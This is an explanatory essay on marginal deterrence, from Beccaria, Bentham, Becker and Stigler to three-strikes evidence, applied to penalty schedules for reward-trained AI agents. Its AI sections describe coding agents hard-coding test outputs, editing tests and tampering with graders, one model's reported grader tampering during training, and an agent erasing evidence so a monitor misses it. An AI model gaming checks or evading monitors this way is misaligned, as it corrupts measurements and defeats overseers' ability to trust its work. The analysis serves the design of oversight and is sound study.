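# Marginal deterrence and graduated penalties for learning agents

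## What is marginal deterrence, and what counts as a penalty for a learning agent?

Marginal deterrence is the incentive to commit a lesser violation rather than a graver one. It comes from the difference between the two expected penalties, so a legal system can punish every violation harshly and still provide none. The idea is part of the economics of crime and has a newer application to AI systems that learn from reward, because these systems sometimes earn more reward by breaking a rule than by following it.

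Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, credit the term "marginal deterrence" to a 1970 article by the economist George Stigler. The article, reprinted as *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), gives two cases. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an assailant risks nothing more by killing the victim. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, "he had just as well take $5,000". Penalties like these may well frighten most people into obeying the law. But an agent that still gains more from some violation than from compliance will not be deterred, and equal penalties give it no reason to choose the lesser violation.

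### The idea before economics

Montesquieu described marginal deterrence in 1748, more than two centuries before the term existed. He wrote that robbers in Russia, where robbery and murder carried the same punishment, always murdered their victims. In China, where robbers were cut to pieces only if they had also killed, he wrote that they robbed without killing. He gave no figures, and the two countries differed in many ways besides their penal codes, so the comparison illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. He thought English highwaymen refrained from murder because a robber could hope for transportation to the colonies and a murderer could not. This example is more useful because it illustrates how two offences can carry the same penalty on paper but differ in their expected penalty, which is the probability that a violation is detected and punished, multiplied by the size of the penalty.

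Beccaria states the general rule in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. If two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from committing the more harmful one when it offers the greater advantage. He imagined a scale of crimes, from those that would dissolve society down to the smallest private injustice, with a matching scale of punishments. He doubted that anyone could calculate such a scale exactly and asked only that the legislator mark its main divisions and keep them in order. In this subject, those divisions are called tiers, which are classes of violations that carry the same penalty. Spacing is the difference in expected penalty between successive tiers.

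Jeremy Bentham turned the rule into a ranked list of aims in his 1789 chapter *Of the Proportion between Punishments and Offences*. He wrote that the legislator should first try to prevent all offences worth preventing. If a man "must needs commit an offense of some kind", the next aim is to lead him to the less mischievous one, and after that to have him do no more mischief than his purpose requires. Bentham's example for this last aim is a beating. If ten blows bring the same punishment as five, anyone who has given five "will be sure to give you five more". The same holds for stealing ten shillings instead of five.

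Bentham also saw that graduated penalties can fail when the highest one is too low. Some Anglo-Saxon laws set a price for killing a man: 200 shillings for a peasant, six times that for a nobleman and thirty-six times for the king. The tiers were in the right order and far apart, but an heir to the throne who killed the king would owe only 7,200 shillings, and there was no fixed limit on what he could gain. A penalty cap is the largest penalty that can be imposed or that still has an effect. It leaves some agents undeterred however well the tiers below it are arranged.

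### Becker, Stigler and the case against maximal penalties

Polinsky and Shavell describe the economics of law enforcement as essentially dormant from Bentham until 1968, when Gary Becker published an article that treated crime as an ordinary choice. In the model of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprinted text, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The expected utility of the offence is

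EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the gain from the offence in money and satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into utility. For a person who is indifferent to risk and has no better use of the time, the formula reduces to a comparison: the offence pays if Y is larger than p × f. A fine of $1,000 with one chance in ten of conviction is then worth $100 to the offender as a deterrent.

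Police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs little more to impose than a small one. Suppose the state cuts the share of offenders it catches from one in ten to one in a hundred and raises the fine from $1,000 to $10,000. The expected penalty stays at $100, so the number of offences stays the same, and the state saves most of the cost of catching people. By the same calculation, it can keep saving money this way until the chance of detection is close to zero and the fine is enormous. The puzzle is why any penalty should be less than maximal. Becker thought that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had moved in this direction, imposing harsh sentences on the few offenders they caught.

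Becker assumes that society wants to minimise the total loss from crime, which is the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Net damage is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders, since offenders are members of society too. If detection and punishment cost nothing, the best fine equals the harm that one further offence would do, and an offence should go ahead if the offender gains more from it than everyone else loses. The cost of guards, buildings and lost earnings is a further reason to keep prison sentences below the maximum. The optimal number of offences is usually above zero.

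These considerations limit the total amount of punishment, but they do not by themselves rule out combining a tiny chance of conviction with a huge sentence. Becker needed other reasons to reject that combination. Juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is far too harsh. Offenders may also like risk, in which case a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a proportionally higher sentence does. Becker cited two statistical studies of seven major felonies in the United States, and both usually found that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence.

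Stigler rejected the part of this answer that counts the offender's gain. He asked what evidence there was that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson, when it has branded that satisfaction illicit. With some irony, he allowed a few exceptions, such as a thief who reduces the state's welfare spending and an arsonist who warms the neighbouring houses. He argued that such gains are too rare and too small to explain why punishments have limits.

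Stigler's own explanation doesn't require judging the value of an offender's pleasure. In Becker's formula, if p and f are fixed, expected utility always rises with the gain Y. A uniform penalty, however severe, therefore makes the larger crime more attractive to anyone who intends to commit a crime, which Stigler called an "incitement to larger crime". Removing the incitement requires the expected penalty to rise with the gain, so penalties for lesser offences must stay below the maximum to leave room for higher ones. How much room is needed depends on the gain from each violation. Stigler added that convicting innocent people also weakens marginal deterrence, because it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect.

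The disagreement matters most when punishment costs nothing to impose and the offender's gain has no value to anyone else. Becker concluded that penalties should then be high enough to eliminate the offence. By Stigler's argument, they should still be limited as long as someone remains undeterred and could commit a worse offence. However, Polinsky and Shavell point out that making penalties rise steeply enough to deter the gravest acts may require setting those for minor offences so low that people who would otherwise have committed no offence are tempted to commit one.

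All of this is derived from theory, but Becker's article also includes data on the penalties offenders faced. In 1960 American courts convicted someone for about 58 percent of known murders and 11 percent of known larcenies, and the average time served in state prisons was about 121 months for murder and 20 for larceny. Multiplying the conviction rate by the time served gives an expected penalty of about 70 months for murder and 2 months for larceny, a difference of about 68 months. The data don't show whether this difference led any robber to spare a victim.

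### How an agent learns from reward

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that pursues a task through a series of actions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes the agent's surroundings in the standard way, as a set of observations the agent can receive, a set of actions it can take, a rule that determines what it observes next, and a reward function that scores the result with a number. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

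For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply the reward in place of a learned model of human preferences. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes this arrangement and pairs it with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. A policy gradient method runs many episodes, compares each episode's reward with the average, and adjusts the weights so that actions in above-average episodes become more probable and those in below-average episodes less so. Because the adjustment does not depend on how the agent obtained the reward, it strengthens reward hacking (obtaining reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure) as readily as good work.

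Suppose a coding agent must repair a faulty function and earns a reward of 1 for passing the tests. It can attempt an honest repair, which passes in 20 percent of episodes because the task is difficult. It can hard-code the outputs that the tests expect, which passes in 80 percent because a few of the tests are hidden. Or it can rewrite the grading program so that every submission passes. Most developers would consider rewriting the grader the most serious violation, since it corrupts the measurement. A monitor, which may be a person, program or model, inspects the agent's behaviour for violations and catches each kind of cheating half the time. The table gives the average reward for each option under two invented penalty schedules.

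| What the agent does | No penalty | Deduct 1 for either violation | Deduct 1 for hard-coding, 1.8 for rewriting the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hard-codes the expected outputs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rewrites the grading program | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the agent begins by attempting honest repairs 90 percent of the time, hard-coding 8 percent and rewriting the grader 2 percent, the average reward without penalties is about 0.26. Honest repair earns less than that average, so it becomes less probable even though it sometimes succeeds. The uniform deduction lowers the reward for cheating, but both violations still earn more than honest repair and, as with Stigler's thief, the more serious one earns the most. With the larger deduction for rewriting the grader, hard-coding earns the highest reward, which is still cheating but does less damage. A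 deduction above 1.2 for hard-coding would then give honest repair the highest reward.

Becker's reasons for restraint mostly don't explain why developers shouldn't deduct 1,000 for every violation, since subtracting a larger number from a reward requires no prison and a faked test result benefits nobody. Stigler's reason still applies wherever the deduction has a ceiling, or wherever the monitor misses a violation so often that committing it increases the agent's expected reward despite the penalty.

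Such cases may be hard to avoid. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every test or grader is only a stand-in for what people want, and that sustained training against the stand-in widens the gap between the two. The team also found that Qwen-Turbo, one of its language models, overfitted to the visible tests in 30 percent of its attempts at software repairs, tampered with the evaluation program in about 8 percent, and tampered with the tests' reference answers in about 4 percent.

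The model passed 60 percent of the time overall, 41 percent when it had tampered with the evaluation program, and 72 percent when it had retrieved an existing solution from elsewhere. The figures come from an environment that the team had already hardened against several shortcuts. They are also correlations, so the lower pass rate for tampering may arise because the model tampers mainly on tasks that are already going badly. The figures show that a single model committed violations of different severity during training, which is the situation marginal deterrence addresses, but they don't measure how much reward each violation would have earned on the same task.

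### Three things called a penalty

A training penalty is a deduction from reward that changes the model's weights. The deductions in the table are examples. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* adds similar penalties to the reward for answering medical questions, because models had learned to reveal the answer before reasoning or to put their reasoning outside the required section. Withholding a reward can have the same effect. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of tasks in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, an agent that keeps the tests from running receives zero for that step. Under a policy gradient, that zero acts as a penalty only if other attempts score higher, so a cheating attempt goes unpenalized when every attempt at a hard task scores zero.

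Some safeguards, though, remove an opportunity instead of imposing a penalty. The same environment runs the agent's code under a user account that cannot write to the file holding the reward. Like a bank vault, this restriction blocks one kind of violation, and it leaves the payoffs of the others unchanged.

A stated penalty is a sanction described in a model's instructions, with no change to the model's weights. A developer might write that the system will end the session if the agent edits a test, and that it will report the agent and revoke its access if the agent touches the grading program. A stated penalty is more like a criminal code than a training penalty is, because the threat comes before the act. It can affect behavior only through what the model has already learned about such text. A developer can also state a penalty that nobody will carry out, or apply a training penalty without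 mentioning it in the instructions.

The remaining kind of penalty is what developers do to a deployed system after catching it in a violation. They may restrict it, for example by cutting off its internet access, or retrain it, or shut it down. Restriction can reduce violations without deterring anything, just as Becker noted that replacing fines with imprisonment lowers the number of offences at least for a while because prisoners cannot commit them. Retraining becomes a training penalty once developers score the recorded violation and update the weights. Shutdown does not update any weights, and a system that has stopped running will not face the same choice again. Shutdown could influence behaviour beforehand only if the system had some information that it would follow a violation and its policy responded to that information, in which case shutdown would work much like a stated penalty.

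Marginal deterrence has different requirements in training, in prompts and after deployment. During training, the graver violation must earn less reward on average than the lesser one in the episodes the agent runs, but the agent does not need to anticipate the penalty. A penalty stated in a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it works only if the model connects the threat with its own next action and treats the worse threat as worse. A sanction after deployment also depends on anticipation, unless developers use it for further training. A set of graduated deductions could therefore steer a model away from the gravest violations during training, yet have no effect when the same gradations are written into a prompt.

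## How far apart must the penalties for different violations be?

Graduated penalties restrain an undeterred agent only if, between a lesser violation and a graver one, the expected penalty rises by more than the gain does. Let b be what the agent gains from a violation compared with complying, p the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and f the size of the penalty. A violation in tier i is then worth bᵢ − pᵢfᵢ to the agent, and compliance is worth zero. An undeterred agent prefers tier i to a graver tier j only if bᵢ − pᵢfᵢ is larger than bⱼ − pⱼfⱼ, which rearranges to

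pⱼfⱼ − pᵢfᵢ > bⱼ − bᵢ.

The left side is the spacing between the two tiers, and the right side is the additional gain from the more serious violation. *Marginal Deterrence and Escalating Penalties*, a preliminary draft by Basili and Nicita, derives the same condition for two offences with an equal chance of detection, where the fines must differ by more than the difference in gain divided by p. Both versions assume that the agent is indifferent to risk and chooses whatever has the highest average payoff.

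A developer needs to know how harmful each violation is in order to rank them, but harm does not appear in the condition, so the distance between the tiers depends on what the agent gains. A very harmful violation that tempts nobody needs only a small penalty. In *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, Wilde (1992) found that his model implies larger sanctions for more harmful acts only in special cases.

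### A coding agent with three ways to cheat

Suppose a coding agent can hard-code a test, edit the test file or tamper with the grader. The three violations gain it 1, 1.5 and 2 units of reward, and the monitor catches each half the time. (All the numbers are invented.) If the developer sets the penalties at 4, 4.5 and 5, the expected penalties are 2, 2.25 and 2.5. Each is larger than the gain from that violation, so the agent does best by complying.

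Then the agent meets a task so hard that honest work earns 1.2 less than usual. Every violation now gains it 1.2 more relative to honest work. The table shows each violation's gain minus its expected penalty.

| Violation | Ordinary task, penalties 4, 4.5, 5 | Difficult task, penalties 4, 4.5, 5 | Difficult task, penalties 4, 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes a test | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edits the test file | −0.75 | 0.45 | −0.3 |
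| Tampers with the grader | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Under the first schedule the agent tampers with the grader. The penalties are in the right order, but the expected penalty rises by only 0.25 per tier while the gain rises by 0.5. Under the second schedule the expected penalty rises by 1 per tier, and hard-coding becomes the agent's best choice. The agent still cheats, but it does less damage, and the developer hasn't raised the penalty for the mildest violation.

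The additional 1.2 doesn't change which violation the agent prefers, because it raises the value of all three equally. With these gains, any schedule whose penalties differ by more than 1 between successive tiers will make hard-coding the most attractive of the three. The right proportions aren't enough, because halving the second schedule to 2, 3 and 4 preserves them but makes all three violations equally attractive.

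Some tasks also change the differences between the gains. If a task multiplies the gains by 2.5, the three violations bring 2.5, 3.75 and 5, and under penalties of 4, 6 and 8 they net 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the agent tampers with the grader again. The developer therefore has to set the spacing between penalties for the tasks where graver violations add the most gain, and may not have seen those tasks.

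Unequal detection has a larger effect. If the monitor catches tampering with the grader only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the agent can erase the evidence, a penalty of 8 averages only 1.6, and tampering is worthwhile for the agent even on an ordinary task. On the difficult task, hard-coding nets 0.2 and tampering nets 3.2 − 0.2f, so the penalty for tampering must exceed 15, nearly double the original 8, before the agent prefers to hard-code.

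Ranking violations by gravity does not determine how far apart their penalties must be. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes a framework for planning agents in which domain experts and ethicists set the penalties, and illustrates it with a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 marks a grave violation. The framework also includes other objectives, such as how long a plan takes to carry out. If a planner treated one penalty point as equal to one minute, it would choose a 3-point violation over a 1-point violation whenever that saved more than two minutes. Whether the steps on such a scale are large enough therefore depends on how much the planner can gain by committing a graver violation.

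### When penalties have a ceiling

Every tier has to fit beneath the penalty cap. If all violations have the same chance of detection p, the cap is F, and the mildest and gravest violations bring gains of b₁ and bₙ, then the penalty for the mildest must stay below

F − (bₙ − b₁) / p.

For the coding agent, a cap of 8 gives 8 − 1/0.5 = 6. The next table compares three schedules that all set the penalty for tampering with the grader at the cap. Cheating again gains the agent an additional 1.2 on the difficult task and 2.2 on a very difficult one.

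| Penalties | Difficult task | Very difficult task |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | Hard-codes, netting 0.2 | Hard-codes, netting 1.2 |
| 5.8, 6.9, 8 | Complies | Hard-codes, netting 0.3 |
| 7, 7.5, 8 | Complies | Tampers with the grader, netting 0.2 |

Raising the lowest penalty from 4 to 5.8 stops the agent from cheating on the difficult task, and the agent still chooses the mildest violation on the very difficult one. Raising it further, to 7, changes which violation the agent commits but deters no additional cheating. The penalty for tampering cannot go any higher, so an agent that can reach the grader will cheat whenever the additional gain exceeds 2.

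A penalty of 7 would still deter more of the agents that can hard-code a test but cannot reach the grader, because they have no worse violation to turn to. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out this conflict. How a developer should resolve it depends on how many agents can reach the grader.

A cap combined with weak detection is worse. If the cap is 8 and the monitor catches tampering 20 percent of the time, the agent nets 0.4 from tampering even on an ordinary task. To make hard-coding more attractive than tampering, the developer would have to cut the penalty for hard-coding below 1.2, and the agent would then profit from hard-coding on ordinary tasks too. One solution is better detection. Polinsky and Shavell note that police can deter kidnappers from killing by trying harder to catch those who do. For the coding agent, raising detection of tampering from 20 percent to just over 37.5 percent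 would make penalties of 4, 6 and 8 work again.

Legislators also face limits on how severe penalties can be. In *Marginal deterrence at work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019) compared the sentences of 8,071 inmates in American prisons, using the death penalty as a sign that a state had a higher maximum punishment. By their most conservative estimate, sentences for the same type of crime were about 19 percent longer in states with the death penalty, or roughly 2.4 years for the average inmate. The difference was larger for graver crimes, so these states also had steeper schedules. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and voters who believe in retribution might want both the death penalty and long sentences for serious crimes. The data also cover only the penalties that courts impose, not how offenders respond to them. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2013) studied offenders' responses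 in *A Note on Marginal Deterrence* and report that deaths in Sardinian kidnappings became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping.

### How steep the best schedule is

The spacing condition gives the smallest difference between penalties that will steer an undeterred agent toward the lesser violation. Economists have also asked which penalty schedule is best for society when detection costs money. Their answers depend heavily on whether the authorities can look for each offence separately.

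Polinsky and Shavell call enforcement "general" when one activity uncovers several kinds of offence, as when a police officer at the roadside sees both litterers and speeders. The probabilities of detecting these offences are then equal, or at least rise and fall together. Detection must be likely enough to deter the most harmful acts, whose penalties are already at the maximum, so minor acts don't need maximum penalties. The best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, up to the maximum, so penalties rise with harm even if each person has only one offence available.

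Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, showed that penalties may need to rise more steeply when people can choose between offences. This result also assumes general enforcement, meaning that the authorities cannot set their effort separately for each act. If they can, the best penalties are all equal. This is consistent with marginal deterrence because the spacing condition concerns expected penalties, which also depend on the chance of detection. An authority can use the maximum penalty for both murder and robbery and still create the spacing by looking harder for murder.

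AI developers may use both kinds of enforcement. A model that reads an agent's whole transcript looks for every violation at once, like the officer at the roadside. A program that checks whether the grading file has changed looks for only one, and a developer can run it as often as necessary. Graduated penalties are more useful for violations that only the transcript reader can find.

Polinsky and Shavell explain the steeper schedule by comparing people who have one harmful act available with people who have two. In an invented example, a small spill of pollution does $100 of harm and a large one does $500. Inspectors detect half of all spills, and no polluter can pay more than $800, so the expected fine for a large spill cannot exceed $400. If polluters could make only small spills, the best fine for one would be $200, because the expected fine would then equal the $100 harm.

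Now take a polluter who can make either spill and would gain $107 from the small one or $410 from the large one. With a $200 fine for the small spill, the polluter nets $7 from it and $10 from the large one, so it makes the large one. If the fine falls to $190, the small spill nets $12 and the polluter switches to it. Society then gains $7 instead of losing $90 (the large spill's $500 of harm minus the $410 gain). The lower fine also tempts a polluter who would gain $97 from a small spill and had been complying, but that costs society only $3.

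The argument counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which Stigler rejected. If only harm counts, the polluter's switch saves $400 and the newly tempted offender costs $100. The lower fine is then worthwhile only if it tempts fewer than four compliant polluters for each one it steers away from a large spill. A developer who wants to lower the penalty for minor cheating would need to estimate both numbers.

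*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) extended the analysis from two acts to a continuous range. Mookherjee and Png assumed that the authorities monitor all acts at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them at different rates. They found that the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

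Crinò and colleagues explain that, in the model, offenders differ in how much they gain from crime, and those who gain most also gain most from making a crime worse. The authorities cannot tell these types apart, so they must set one schedule of penalties for everyone. To move one type to a milder crime, they must raise the penalties for the crime it now commits and every graver crime, until they reach the cap.

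This means that when monitoring becomes more expensive, the authorities lower the penalties for every act below the gravest, even though they also detect fewer crimes. Crinò and colleagues describe three acts, of which A is the gravest and already carries the maximum penalty, and C is the mildest. When monitoring costs rise, the authorities permit C to save money and detect A and B less often. Some people who used to commit B now find A more attractive. The authorities cannot raise the penalty for A, so they have to lower the penalty for B.

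If all offenders were identical, graduated penalties would be unnecessary in this deterrence model. The authorities would permit everything up to some level of harm and impose the maximum penalty for anything worse. Copies of a single AI model share one policy, but they are not identical offenders because they work on different tasks, and the gain from cheating varies from task to task, as it did for the coding agent. A developer who cannot tell in advance which tasks make cheating most tempting is in much the same position as the authorities in the deterrence model.

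The advice to permit very minor acts also depends on counting offenders' gains. A developer's reason to leave a trivial shortcut unpunished would be to save room under the cap for the penalties for more serious violations, and that reason disappears if there is plenty of room.

### When investigators cannot keep up

In the models so far, one agent's chance of detection does not depend on what other agents do. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, drop this assumption because a tax office or police force cannot hire more investigators at short notice. In their model, two people each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe crime. The authorities receive an imprecise signal of what each person did, but can investigate only one of them, so they investigate whoever looks worse. If both commit the same crime, each has a one in two chance of being investigated.

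As a result, crime by one person makes crime safer for the other. Suppose the maximum penalty is 10 and applies to both severe and moderate crimes. A severe crime brings a gain of 5.2 and a moderate crime 2.6. Someone who commits a severe crime while the other person obeys the law is investigated 80 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of 8. So if both are obeying the law, neither has a reason to stop. But if both commit severe crimes, each is investigated only half the time. The expected penalty falls to 5, each nets 0.2, and again neither has a reason to change. The same penalties can therefore lead to no crime or to what Bond and Hagerty call a crime wave.

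Lowering the penalty for the moderate crime can end the crime wave. Suppose the penalty falls to 7, and that when one person commits the moderate crime and the other the severe one, the authorities investigate the moderate offender 33 percent of the time and the severe offender 67 percent of the time. The first person to switch to the moderate crime now nets about 0.3, slightly more than the 0.2 from not switching. The other person, facing the 67 percent rate, no longer gains from the severe crime and does best by stopping. The first person is then the only offender left and does best by stopping too.

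Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction in the moderate penalty always helps if people settle into the worse of the possible outcomes. If they settle into the better one, a reduction often backfires because it tempts people who were obeying the law, and it always backfires when the authorities' signal is imprecise enough. In the better outcome, adding investigators can also make severe crime more common, although it makes complete compliance more common too. The added investigators raise the risk more for a moderate offender among other moderate offenders than for someone who stands out by committing a severe crime, so moving up to the severe crime adds less risk than before. Better information about whom to investigate doesn't have this drawback.

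A team of human reviewers that can read only a fixed number of transcripts a day has the same limitation. If many agents begin cheating at once, the team is less likely to read any one cheater's transcript. An automated monitor that reads every transcript avoids the problem unless it passes suspicious cases to people who cannot read them all. Bond and Hagerty's model describes people who respond to each other's choices, and it doesn't establish whether AI agents would settle into similar patterns.

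### Penalties for repeat violations

Penalties can also escalate with repeat offenses, so that an agent receives a larger penalty for its second hard-coded test than for its first. Penalties based on severity are instead larger for tampering with the grader than for hard-coding a test.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, found graduated sanctions in many of the arrangements that had lasted. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of her principles, describes sanctions "depending on the seriousness and context of the offense". Context could include an offender's record.

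Economists have found it harder to justify raising penalties for repeat offences than for more serious ones. Polinsky and Shavell argue that if a factory pays for all the harm it causes each time, its record is irrelevant, and a higher fine for the second offence would deter it too much. Escalation can help when penalties are too low to begin with, because the threat of a higher penalty next time adds to the deterrent now, and a record may show who is likely to offend again. *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Miceli, 2013) gives another justification, which depends on the authorities being uncertain about what offenders gain. In an experiment with people, however, *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues) found that fines that fell from the first offence to the second reduced risky behaviour more than fines that rose.

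Raising penalties for repeat offences can also undo the grading of penalties by gravity. Basili and Nicita imagine five offences with fines from €20 to €100, each of which rises by €20 when someone repeats the same offence. Committing the fourth offence a second time then costs €100, the same as committing the fifth for the first time, so anyone who gains more from the fifth will commit that instead. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency*, a later version of their work, concludes that combining escalation with grading by gravity may produce an inconsistent system.

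The same thing can happen to the coding agent. Suppose the penalties are 4 for hard-coding tests, 6 for editing the test file and 8, the maximum, for tampering with the grader. The agent faces a series of very difficult tasks and considers only the task at hand. It begins by hard-coding tests. When the monitor catches it, the developer adds 4 to the penalty for hard-coding, which is then no longer worthwhile. Editing the test file still carries a penalty of 6 and yields a net gain of 0.7, so the agent moves up a tier and does that instead. When the monitor catches it again, the developer raises the penalty for editing to 8, and the agent's best remaining choice is the next tier up, tampering with the grader.

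Counting all earlier violations together would solve this if there were no cap. After the first offence, the penalties would be 8, 10 and 12, and the agent would comply. With a cap of 8, all three penalties would be 8, and the agent would go straight to the grader.

Basili and Nicita propose a second kind of sanction for repeat offenders, modelled on the penalty points that many countries record against drivers. More serious traffic offences bring larger fines and more points, and a driver who collects too many points temporarily loses their licence. Because repeat offenders are punished by suspension instead of higher fines, the gaps between fines for different offences can be preserved. A developer could similarly set larger deductions for more serious violations and withdraw an agent's tools after repeated violations.

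*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines the two in a set of rules for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge. Violations lead to warnings, then limits on how often an agent can contribute, then suspended privileges and finally a ban, and more serious violations count for more. Johnson points out that an agent without memory of earlier interactions may not know that it has a record, so the system lets agents and their operators look it up. Limits and suspensions also contain the damage from an agent that ignores the threat of sanctions. A simulation with 100 agents tested other parts of the design but never used the sanctions.

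*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes sanctions in a simulated society of AI agents. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Half of the repeat crimes came within about an hour of game time after a sanction. The agent's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. In the spacing condition, f is the penalty as the agent values it. For this agent, f was close to zero or negative, so larger steps between the tiers would have given it no reason to choose a lesser crime.

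## Do badly spaced penalties lead to worse violations?

Flat penalties can make violations worse by raising the share of remaining violations that are grave, or by raising the total number of grave violations. The share can rise while that total falls, because a harsh flat penalty also deters some people from offending at all. Most of the evidence comes from studies of criminals and drivers. For AI systems there are derivations and one loosely related experiment.

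### Prison sentences across American states

Crinò and colleagues, who found longer sentences in states with the death penalty, mainly tested whether lawmakers and courts behave as the theory predicts. Using data on people arrested between 1953 and 2003, they matched each inmate's offence to one of the 43 levels of severity in the federal sentencing guidelines, where attempted trespass is level 1, unarmed robbery level 21 and first-degree murder level 43. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as that for attempted trespass. Some states had much steeper schedules than others. Oregon's was 23 times as steep as Minnesota's, although some state estimates rest on only a few dozen inmates.

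A belief in retribution could also produce penalties that rise with the severity of the offence, so Crinò and colleagues tested whether penalties are lower where monitoring is expensive, which the theory predicts but retribution does not. They measured this expense by police wages and compared inmates arrested in the same year for equally severe offences. Where police wages were one standard deviation lower, sentences were about 8 percent longer, or roughly one year for the average inmate. A second analysis compared each state with itself over time and gave similar results. They do not interpret these relations as causal, because a state chooses its penalties and its policing together.

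In a 2017 working paper, Crinò and colleagues asked whether steeper penalty schedules are associated with milder crimes. They split the states into a steeper half and a flatter half. Within the steeper half, a schedule one standard deviation steeper was associated with an average offence level 8.6 percent lower. They found no relation within the flatter half, although moving from a flat schedule to a moderately steep one should also reduce severity.

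Each half contains only about 20 states, and the sample leaves out inmates sentenced to life in prison or death. A state that punishes grave crimes very harshly probably gives more of those sentences, so its worst offenders would be missing from the data and its average offence would look milder. These limits make the working paper weak evidence that offenders respond to the spacing of penalties.

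### California's three-strikes law

California allows a better test because it changed the spacing of its penalties abruptly in 1994, and only for some offenders. Under its three-strikes law, a conviction for any offence on a list that ran from burglary to murder counted as a first strike, and any felony after that counted as another. A second strike doubled the sentence. A third brought 25 years to life, or three times the usual sentence if that was longer, so a thief and a robber on their third strike could face the same term.

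Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, used the fact that the order of a person's past crimes affected their number of strikes. Suppose two people each have one conviction for theft and one for burglary, and only burglary is on the list. The person who committed the burglary first has two strikes, because the later theft counts, while the other has only one. Before 1994 the two would have faced similar sentences for a new offence. Iyengar compared people with the same past crimes in different orders, before and after the law, using arrest records from Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego from 1990 to 1999. She counted only past convictions from before the law, so the law could not have influenced their order.

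| Estimated change after the law | Facing a second strike | Facing a third strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending within two years | down 9 points (18%) | down 14 points (28%) |
| Chance that a new offence is violent | up 4 points | up about 9 points |
| Chance that a new offence is outside California | up 6 points | up 8.5 points |

The three-strikes law reduced reoffending, but the offences that remained were more often violent. Among people facing a third strike, robbery and rape made up a larger share of new offences, while burglary and theft made up a smaller share. Robbery, like burglary, is a way to take other people's property, but it involves force.

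Iyengar estimates that California's law deterred about 74,000 violent and 148,000 non-violent crimes a year, but added about 21,000 violent crimes a year by shifting offenders towards graver offences. On those figures, violent crime still fell by about 53,000 a year, though the law also moved an estimated 50,000 crimes to other states. The results therefore support the claim that flat penalties worsen the mix of offences, but they do not show that the law increased violence in California.

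The mix of crimes may have worsened without anyone switching to a graver crime. If 30 of 100 repeat offenders commit violent crimes, and a new law deters 30 of the 70 non-violent offenders but none of the violent ones, the violent share rises from 30 to 43 percent although nobody has changed crimes. Iyengar acknowledges this problem and reports that about three-quarters of the fall in crime came from non-violent offenders. She writes that if this explains her result, the law encouraged no additional crime but failed to deter violence.

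She gives several reasons to think that some offenders did switch. People with no strikes became 8 points less likely to commit a listed offence, which suggests that they considered the penalties when choosing crimes. The violent share rose only because of robbery and rape, but if the cause had been that non-violent offenders were deterred, the share of every violent crime should have risen. A larger share of the people charged with rape were also charged with burglary or theft from the same incident, as would happen if burglars had become more willing to commit a worse crime once inside. This evidence doesn't show how much of the 9-point rise came from switching.

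The results for a second strike are harder to reconcile with the theory. Doubling all sentences doubles the gaps between them. If theft carried 2 years and robbery 5, the gap would grow from 3 years to 6, which should make robbery less attractive relative to theft. Yet the violent share rose by 4 points. Iyengar suggests that offenders may care less about each additional year as a sentence gets longer, so that adding 6 years to a 4-year sentence deters no more than adding 3 years to a 2-year sentence. The explanation that the law mainly deterred non-violent offenders doesn't require this assumption.

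Police could also have started charging the same conduct as a more serious crime. Iyengar thinks this is unlikely because officers making an arrest at the scene would rarely know how many strikes a suspect had. She also repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in 1992 and found no significant change, so the shift does not seem to have begun before the law.

Other studies disagree about which crimes the law affected. Iyengar cites Marvell and Moody's comparison of states, which found little effect on overall crime but a significant increase in murders. In her own data, the share of murders among new offences fell. She attributes this to the death penalty, which premeditated murder could still bring and which is harsher than the third-strike sentence. She also cites Helland and Tabarrok, who found that the law deterred mostly violent offenders, which would lower the share of violent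 offences.

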